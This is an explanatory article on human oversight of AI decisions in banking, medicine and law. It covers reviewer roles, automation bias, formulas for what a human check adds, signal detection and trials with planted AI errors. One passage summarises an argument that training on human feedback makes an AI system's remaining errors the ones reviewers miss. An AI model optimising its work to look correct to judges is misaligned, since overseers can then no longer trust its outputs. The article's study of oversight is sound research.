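# Human reviewers, supervisors and interrupters of AI in medicine, finance and law

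## Assistance, automation and the three human roles

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Banks use AI to score loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and lawyers to draft filings, and in each setting someone usually has the job of catching its mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, to which an organisation must assign people who have the means to monitor the system and intervene. They call it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The definition covers both a clerk who approves every output and an engineer who looks at a chart once a week, though they will catch very different mistakes.

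### One loan application, four arrangements

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a $20,000 loan that they could easily repay. The bank's AI system mistakes their monthly income for their yearly income and outputs "decline".

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only advises. For example, a loan officer reads the file, including the payslips, looks at the AI's estimate of the risk, and decides whether to approve the loan. The officer has a fair chance of noticing if the estimate does not match the payslips.

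The bank could instead have the AI produce each decision and the officer approve it before the letter goes out. The payslips are still in the file, but the officer's screen now opens on a finished decision with an approval button, and more cases are waiting in a queue.

Alternatively, the refusal letter goes out at once, and the officer later checks a sample of the past week's decisions and a chart of refusal rates. The officer will notice this applicant's refusal only if it is in the sample, or if the same misreading has affected enough people to visibly change the refusal rate.

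Finally, the AI may decide alone, and the officer can only halt it. Halting the system protects later applicants but does not help this one, whom the AI has already refused.

The bank is using AI assistance if a person decides each case before anything takes effect, and AI automation if the output takes effect without that decision. By this definition, the officer who presses the approve button is still using assistance, but only barely. The three human roles differ in when the person acts, what they see and what they can change.

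| Role | When the person acts | What the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Before an output takes effect | One case: the AI's output and, usually, the evidence behind it | That output, by accepting, changing or rejecting it |
| Supervisor | While the system runs, often after the output has taken effect | Alerts, samples and summary figures | How the system runs from now on, and any past decision that is still reversible |
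| Interrupter | When something looks wrong | Whatever signal reaches them, such as an alarm or a complaint | Whether the system, or a pending action, goes ahead |

These names are a working classification, not legal terms, and one person can hold more than one of the roles. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about their own categories. In their hospital example, an AI tool checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. A radiologist who corrects its report on one patient is acting as a reviewer. A clinical safety officer who watches a dashboard for signs that the tool's accuracy is slipping is a supervisor, and a clinical lead who suspends the tool for the affected conditions is an interrupter. If the radiologist also reports a run of similar errors, they are doing part of the supervisor's job. The same researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers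 and found that dividing the work could leave neither of them responsible.

Much of the literature uses older phrases, calling a reviewer a "human in the loop" and a supervisor or an interrupter a "human on the loop". In its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, the European Commission lists both as ways of securing oversight and adds a broader one, "human in command". In the debate over autonomous weapons, a person in the loop has to start the attack, while a person on the loop can abort it. The phrases are useful but imprecise. Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" for people who help to train a model and may never see a live decision. "Human on the loop" covers both an officer who studies refusal rates every morning and one who can stop the system but has no information.

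### Levels of automation

The line between assistance and automation is harder to draw in practice than in theory, and engineers faced this difficulty long before AI reached banks. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles whose designers had to decide how much of the handling to give a computer. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and one level higher it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At the highest level, the computer acts without regard to the human.

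Sheridan explained in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance. Sheridan answered that the scale was never intended as design guidance in the original paper.

A single scale also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. For the loan, the stages are pulling the credit record, estimating the chance of default, choosing "approve" or "decline", and sending the letter. One bank could fully automate the record-pulling and the letter and leave all the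 judgement to the officer. Another could automate the estimate and the choice and have the officer press "send", and both would tell a regulator that a person makes every lending decision.

### How assistance turns into automation

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), argue that designers often automate a decision by accident when they meant to support it. The system usually shows the person a recommendation with an explanation. Because it has finished its analysis before the person starts, the person works backwards from the answer, asking whether it seems justified, instead of forwards from the evidence. This can introduce bias, and the person drifts into passively supervising the system one case at a time. The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment of its own, so it explains how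 this drift could happen but not how often it does.

One way to tell assistance from automation is to ask what the officer does between opening the file and pressing the button. If nothing the officer does there could change the answer, the bank has automated the decision and the officer only signs it. Lawmakers have also had to make this distinction, and they have their own tests for it. Automation was already creating such jobs in 1983, when the US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

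Some tools leave more of the analysis with the person. Holmberg and colleagues describe a "reflection machine", which asks decision-makers questions about their own reasoning and offers no answer. They also describe "evaluative AI", which sets out evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Evaluative AI still automates part of the analysis, because the person does not produce the evidence. Making officers record their own judgement before they see the AI's output gets them thinking, but they must then reconcile two separate analyses when they already have a first guess to defend. The three researchers accept that heavy automation may be the better choice where the stakes are small or time is short.

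### Automation bias

An officer who has the payslips on file and still approves the refusal shows automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. Recent work on hiring software, such as *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), still relies on a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking".

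Two kinds of error follow. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the officer never examines a forged payslip because the fraud check raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction or warning, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Approving the mistaken refusal is an example.

Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on research with Mosier. Eighty undergraduates at a simulated flight console followed a moving target with a joystick, reported their position at points on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong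 instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They guessed that the aid was about 81 or 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated opinion of the aid does not explain why they followed it.

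Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. The whole gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right, where its users scored 83.03 and the others 71.85. By subtraction, on the 12 events where the aid failed, its users averaged fewer than six correct responses, while the unaided students got almost all of them right. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss that its people had become much worse at handling the cases the aid gets wrong, which is what it keeps them there to do.

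The pattern holds in a medical task. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 students in the last two years of medical school to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list of medicines included one that the patient should not have, and in one scenario prescribing it was potentially lethal. The system gave correct alerts for three patients, and alerts were switched off for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one.

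| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Withheld a safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Switched off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students could open a standard drug reference with one click, and the researchers had told them to check the alerts against it and to trust the reference if the two disagreed. The effects were large, but the design probably exaggerates one of them, because every faulty scenario combined a false alarm with a missing one. A student who had just dealt with the false alarm may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The participants were also students, few of whom had any training in electronic prescribing. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong alert can leave people worse off than no alert at all, even when they can easily check it.

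Why people behave like this is less clear. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. That fits the flight console but fits the prescribing experiment less well, since the students there had one task at a time, and neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a measurable difference. Earlier studies that Lyell and colleagues discuss suggest that some people make errors of commission because they never look at the contrary evidence, while others look at all of it and follow the machine anyway. A bank that moves the payslips to the top of the screen may help officers in the first group but not those in the second.

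Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" because, they argue, it suggests a failing in the person and so steers organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes. The objection seems right, since relying on a system that is correct 94 times in 100 is a reasonable habit for anyone short of time, even though the same habit produces the errors.

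### Three aims of oversight

Whether an arrangement is good enough depends on what the organisation wants from the person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each harder to achieve than the last.

The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. At the bank, officers would process applications by hand while the system is down. They need to know what state the system left things in, but they do not need to have spotted any individual mistake.

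Error detection is more demanding because the person has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. This is possible only if the error leaves a visible trace, the person knows enough to interpret it, and the available intervention works. An officer who sees a risk score but no payslips cannot detect the misread income, however diligent they are. Seeing the error doesn't help either if the officer lacks the authority to change the outcome.

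The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone so reliably that the two together outperform either alone. Skitka's figures show how hard that is. A student who always followed the aid would have been right on 88 of 100 events, and the students who used it averaged 88.67, a difference that chance could easily produce. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 failures but got about five of the other 88 events wrong, even though the aid had advised them correctly.

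## How to calculate what a human check adds

The students in Skitka's study corrected almost half of the aid's failures but did only slightly better than the aid overall, because they also got some events wrong when its advice was correct. To count both effects, a calculation of what a human check adds needs three numbers: the AI's error rate (e); the catch rate (c), the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects; and the wrong override rate (f), the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

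### The remaining error rate

A decision can still be wrong after the check for two reasons. The AI may have made an error that the reviewer left in place, which happens in e(1 − c) of all cases. Or the AI was right and the reviewer changed its output to a wrong one, which happens in (1 − e)f. The remaining error rate is the sum:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer the error rate would be e, so the check reduces errors only if ec exceeds (1 − e)f, which means the reviewer must correct more errors than they introduce.

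Suppose the bank's AI decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 5% of them wrong, and an officer reviews every decision before it goes out. The officer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 4% of the correct decisions. The officer therefore corrects 30 of the AI's 50 errors, leaving 20, but also turns 38 of the 950 correct decisions into wrong ones. The bank ends up with 58 wrong decisions, eight more than it would have had without the review.

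This officer catches most of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrides only 4% of its good decisions, but does harm overall because the good decisions outnumber the mistakes by 19 to 1. The officer would break even at a wrong override rate of ec/(1 − e), or about 3.2%. Skitka's students did slightly more good than harm, with a wrong override rate of 5.6% against a break-even rate of 6.4%.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) derives an equation of the same form for a tool that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. It counts only missed cancers, but the same reasoning applies here too. The remaining error rate can be rewritten as f + e(1 − c − f), so if f stays the same, improving the AI cannot bring the total below f. At the bank, 4% of decisions would still be wrong after this officer's review even if the AI were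 perfect.

### Why a better AI makes the same reviewer less useful

The next table keeps the officer's two rates fixed, at 60% and 4%, and changes only the AI.

| AI's error rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000, no review | Wrong decisions per 1,000, with review | Break-even wrong override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 112 | 15.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 76 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 50 | 58 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 20 | 47 | 1.2% |
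| 1% | 10 | 44 | 0.6% |

As the AI improves, the officer has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. The officer's review stops helping once the AI's error rate falls below 6.25%. A bank that switches to a better AI but keeps the same review process can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one.

*Human oversight of AI*, an essay in the psychology magazine In-Mind, uses a hypothetical AI tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, compared with 80% for human doctors, to examine how often doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the doctors replaced every output with their own diagnosis, they would double the error rate from 10% to 20%. They can help only by overriding the tool selectively, in a task at which it is better than they are.

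In practice the reviewer's rates will change too. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers who notice the tool becoming more dependable may pay less attention without realising it, which would lower c. But a reviewer who trusts the AI more may override it less, which would lower f. The table is a guide to the direction of the effect, and the organisation has to measure both rates again after any large change to the AI.

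### When some errors cost more

These sums treat every wrong decision as equally bad, which is rarely true. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 1,000 head scans with the same three rates. All of its errors are missed bleeds, and each of the reviewer's wrong overrides sends a healthy patient for a second scan. If a missed bleed does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary scan, the AI alone causes 500 units of harm (50 × 10). Adding the reviewer raises the number of errors from 50 to 58 but reduces the harm to 238 units (20 × 10 + 38).

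A human check can also reduce the number of errors but raise their total cost. A loan officer with a wrong override rate of 3% slightly reduces the number of errors, from 50 to about 48.5, of which 20 are the AI's and about 28.5 are the officer's. If the AI's errors are refusals of good customers and the officer's are loans to people who default, each of the officer's errors may cost the bank twice as much. The total cost then rises from 50 to 77 times the cost of one AI error.

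In general, the check does more good than harm if ec multiplied by the harm from an AI error exceeds (1 − e)f multiplied by the harm from a wrong override. With the original rates, this is true when an AI error does more than about 1.27 times as much harm as a wrong override.

Review also takes time, so it must add even more to be worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model did the reviewing. At the costs the researchers set, skipping review was better if fewer than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. The AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

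### Sensitivity and response bias

Telling reviewers to be more vigilant may raise the catch rate, but whether it helps depends on a distinction from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In oversight, the signal is an AI error. The distinction is between a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and their response bias, which is how readily they object to an output given the same evidence.

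In the standard model, each output gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Lowering the threshold raises c and f together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For yes-or-no decisions, where objecting to an output means reversing it, the formula is

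d′ = z(c) − z(f)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). For the officer in the example, d′ is about 2.0. The table shows what happens if that officer objects more or less readily, and what a more sensitive officer could achieve. The AI still gets 50 cases in 1,000 wrong.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | f | Wrong decisions | Harm if a missed AI error counts ten times |
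|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects less readily | 2.0 | 37% | 1% | 41 | 323 |
| As in the example | 2.0 | 60% | 4% | 58 | 238 |
| Objects more readily | 2.0 | 76% | 10% | 107 | 213 |
| Is more sensitive | 3.0 | 75% | 1% | 22 | 135 |

Pushing the officer to object more often nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions, even though the officer then catches three-quarters of the AI's errors. This does harm overall if all errors are equally bad, but helps overall if missed errors are ten times worse than the others. The more sensitive officer does best in both columns.

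The best threshold for objecting to an output can be calculated in advance. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that it depends on how common errors are and how bad a missed error is compared with a mistaken objection. When 5% of outputs are wrong and both mistakes are equally bad, a reviewer should object only if the evidence is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a mistaken objection, that figure falls to 1.9.

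Telling the officer to be vigilant gives them no information about any particular application. If the instruction makes them open the payslips, it can raise their sensitivity. If it only makes them more suspicious, it shifts their response bias, and they will object to more good decisions as well as more bad ones. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, raise this problem about the European Union's AI law, which requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. They warn that people may overcorrect and discount good outputs, and that providers may have an incentive to encourage overcorrection.

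Response bias can change even when sensitivity does not. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but got no recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before accepting a theme, and those who also got an explanation needed the least. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their evidence thresholds shifted just as much. The experiment tested recommendations, not warnings, and each person judged only 20 puzzles. Still, it shows that an organisation that tracks only accuracy can miss a change in the kind of errors its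 people make.

Reviewers' real sensitivity to AI errors may be far below the d′ of 2.0 in the example. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. Cases where the person and the AI disagree are probably harder than most, but they are also the ones where a reviewer can correct the AI. Explanations of the AI's advice did not consistently help.

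Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for using signal detection theory to study oversight in general. They argue that oversight is effective only if people detect errors reliably, and that separating sensitivity from response bias makes it easier to see which features of the task, the system or the person help or hinder detection. They extend the approach from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, but only if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. A loan officer can check a misread income against a payslip, but whether a refusal was unfair may depend on whether the bank means equal approval rates across groups or equal treatment of applicants with equal incomes. Until the bank decides, nobody can tell whether the officer's objection was a correct detection or a false alarm.

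Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. By that logic, making the payslips easier to see is more likely to raise sensitivity than another reminder to take care.

### Shared errors

The remaining-error formula works only if c describes the errors that this AI makes. Suppose the bank tests its officers on ordinary mistakes and finds that they miss 40%. It multiplies this by the AI's 5% error rate and concludes that officers will miss an AI error in 20 of every 1,000 decisions. But the AI may fail mostly on files that also confuse the officers, such as those of self-employed people with irregular incomes. If the officers therefore miss 80% of the AI's errors, 40 errors per 1,000 decisions get through, twice the estimate. The break-even wrong override rate falls from 3.2% to about 1.1%.

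*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 software experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Some inputs are harder than others and cause even programs with different designs to fail.

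Amoei and colleagues use an invented example to apply the lesson to doctors and AI models. In 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but an audit shows 1.5%. The doctor therefore errs in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with 9.5% of all cases.

Difficulty is only one source of shared errors. A model trained on text written by doctors may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead them. Training can also select for errors that people overlook. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when developers train a system on human feedback, they optimise its research to look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are more likely to be ones that human reviewers miss. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the size of its effect. Errors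 can also be shared because one party sees the other's answer first, as in automation bias.

Berger and colleagues found direct evidence that human and AI errors overlap. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. These tiebreakers were right in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If people found the cases the AI got wrong no harder than other cases, the tiebreakers should have done at least as well when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

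The overlap between AI and human errors is far from total, at least in breast screening. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had both missed at an earlier screening. The models detected 83.0% and 79.8% of these, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the cancers that the radiologists had caught, so the missed cancers were harder for the AI to detect too.

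A smaller study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), found that of 95 cancers, the AI missed eight and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. Seven of the eight cancers the AI missed appeared as a simple mass, compared with seven of the 15 missed by humans. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they suggest that the AI and the human readers tend to miss different kinds of tumour.

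When the same cases are hard for both the tool and the reader, this also affects which improvements are worth making. Strigini and colleagues give an example in which 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. The tool misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. The reader is hardly more likely to miss an easy cancer when the tool fails to mark it, but the reader's miss rate on difficult cancers rises from 40% to 90%. Together, the tool and reader miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the tool's miss rate on easy cancers to a tenth lowers that only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%.

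### Measuring the two rates

An organisation can't calculate c or f from its ordinary records, because those records don't show which of the AI's outputs were wrong.

One method is to seed errors. The bank puts known mistakes among real applications and counts how many the officer corrects, then measures f on cases it has verified as correct. It must make sure that the planted decisions never reach a customer. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener spots them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends seeded errors where natural ones are too rare. It also requires scoring false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer scored only on misses could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

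*EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test. Experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. If the bank's reviewers disagreed with wrong and correct decisions at the overall rates of 44% and 10%, and reversed every decision they disagreed with, the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 123.

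Results from medicine suggest that the 60% catch rate assumed above is too high. In a study summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites another study, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted in clinical notes, though the physicians did not have the source document.

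Even these tests may overstate how well a reviewer catches errors, because artificial errors tend to be more clear-cut than real ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an AI judge scored 0.939 on errors researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors physicians curated. Human reviewers may well show the same gap. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, and people are worse at finding targets when they are rare.

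The mix of cases matters as much as their realism. In the example from Strigini and colleagues, the same reader would miss 61% of the cancers the tool fails to mark in a trial with 20% difficult cancers, but 46% in ordinary screening, with 10% difficult cancers.

Another method is blind second reading, in which a second person judges a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision. The organisation then scores both against that judgement. This tests the reviewer on real errors, but the second reader also makes mistakes, and may make the same ones as the reviewer. A panel can settle disagreements, but it will never see a case that everyone got wrong in the same way.

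Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals run a related audit before adopting a model. Doctors record their own diagnosis first, the model works on the same information, and auditors count how often each was wrong alone and how often both were. The hospital then repeats the audit with doctors using the model, since the first round shows only which errors the doctors could catch in principle. Their example of a limit on shared errors is less practical because, by their own calculation, a doctor and model whose errors were independent would pass it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases.

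The third method is to wait for the outcome. To find missed cancers for the study by Jiang and colleagues, experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 729 patients who later turned out to have cancer. The original readers had reported all of those scans as normal, but the panel judged that about a quarter showed a cancer they should have acted on. Outcomes are often the most convincing evidence, but they arrive late and are incomplete. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a default doesn't prove that the decision to lend was wrong at the time.

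Organisations can most easily collect the share of outputs that reviewers override, but this share equals ec + (1 − e)f, which combines the two rates and measures neither separately. The officer in the first example overrides 68 of 1,000 decisions, or 6.8%. A second officer could reach the same 6.8% by catching all 50 errors and spoiling 18 correct decisions, and a third by catching none and spoiling 68. The bank would have 58 wrong decisions with the first officer, 18 with the second and 118 with the third. *EduPanel* shows how uninformative a count of changes can be. After seeing the AI's ratings, the experts revised 17% of their own where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong.

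## Reviewing AI advice in medicine

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who holds a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree but may diagnose and prescribe independently. In early 2024 the company added an "AI Consult" button to its electronic records. The officer examines the patient, types up the findings and a provisional plan, and can then press the button to get possible diagnoses, tests and treatments from GPT-4o, OpenAI's large language model. The officer may check this advice and may change the plan before signing off the record.

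### Where an error can slip through

An error can occur before the AI produces any advice. The model works only from the typed notes, so if the officer forgets to ask about a symptom, the advice may fit the notes and still be wrong for the patient.

The advice can also contain mistakes, some much easier to spot than others. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 of these consultations. In one, the model read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". The officer who wrote it is unlikely to be misled by that. The model also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude, and a busy officer might well act on that. Omissions are even harder to spot. For a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right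 abdomen, the model failed to suggest a pregnancy test, which the officer could notice only by thinking of the test unprompted.

An officer who doubts the AI's advice needs some way to check it, such as a guideline, a colleague or a test the clinic can run. The signed record looks the same whether the officer checked the advice carefully or not at all, so researchers have had to plant wrong advice to measure how often officers miss it.

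### Experiments with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patient cases from written descriptions. They could use their usual references and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers gave 22 physicians the unaltered recommendations and gave the other 22 a version with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

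Without knowing which group each participant was in, three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

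These averages understate the effect of the planted errors, because they include three cases on which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap in first-choice diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 points, twice the overall gap. The physicians would then have been right on roughly six in ten of the cases with a planted error, assuming these were no harder than the others. Some may have been right because they didn't look at the advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

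The researchers assigned the errors at random, so the trial is good evidence that wrong advice caused the drop. It also shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct advice made a correct decision much more likely, and incorrect advice reduced accuracy below its starting level.

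The size of the effect in Pakistan may not carry over to a hospital. Doctors can't re-examine the patient in a vignette, and nobody is harmed if they answer wrongly. Half of the flawed group's cases contained a planted error, whereas the reviewers in Kenya found harmful advice from the same model in about 8% of consultations, and rare errors are harder to catch. Newer models are wrong less often than GPT-4o, but that doesn't necessarily improve what doctors do when the advice is wrong, which is what the trial measured.

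Radiologists had already shown the same weakness. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. Each image came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system but was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

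| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to needless tests.

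The very experienced group contained only five people, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers never tested the readers without AI. Harder images could therefore explain some of the 60-point drop, although it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

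Later work suggests that AI can mislead readers by drawing their attention away from the cancers it misses. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

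In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, screening with AI support found more cancers than standard reading. The findings above therefore don't show that AI makes breast screening worse overall.

### Trials in which the advice helped

A trial that leaves the AI's answers unaltered measures the combined effect of its good and bad advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses in each answer. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answer.

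Doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions included the right diagnosis in their final lists in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. They corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had the right one. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion.

That last figure overstates how well the doctors resisted bad advice. The 69 seem to include every answer that was right at first, and GPT-5 was probably right on many of those cases too, so the doctors had no bad advice to resist there. GPT-5 alone was right on 77.1% of cases. If it was right equally often on these 69, it gave a wrong suggestion to a doctor who was right only about 16 times. One failure in about 16 is still much better than the experiments with planted errors would suggest, though the number of cases is small. Committing to an answer first may have helped the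 doctors defend it.

The doctors had more trouble accepting good advice. In 93 of those 178 cases, they kept a wrong answer even though the right one was on the screen. As a result, the doctors with AI did much better than those without it but much worse than GPT-5 alone. Sánchez reports a similar gap in an earlier trial with GPT-4. Doctors who could use the model scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

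Doctors in Pakistan benefited even more than the kidney doctors. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial there of 60 physicians trained to use AI. Bentegeac and colleagues report that those with access to the model, whose advice had not been tampered with, scored 71.4%, while those without it scored 42.6%. In another trial, doctors with similar training did much worse when the advice was corrupted.

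A "copilot" gives advice while the doctor is still talking to the patient, whereas the kidney cases were fixed texts with a single suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 of them, software transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of likely diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the doctor's final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% of those without it. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company behind the software.

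The study had an unusually good control for overreliance. The software also ran in the background of the other 120 consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could count how often doctors independently reached the same wrong diagnosis as the software.

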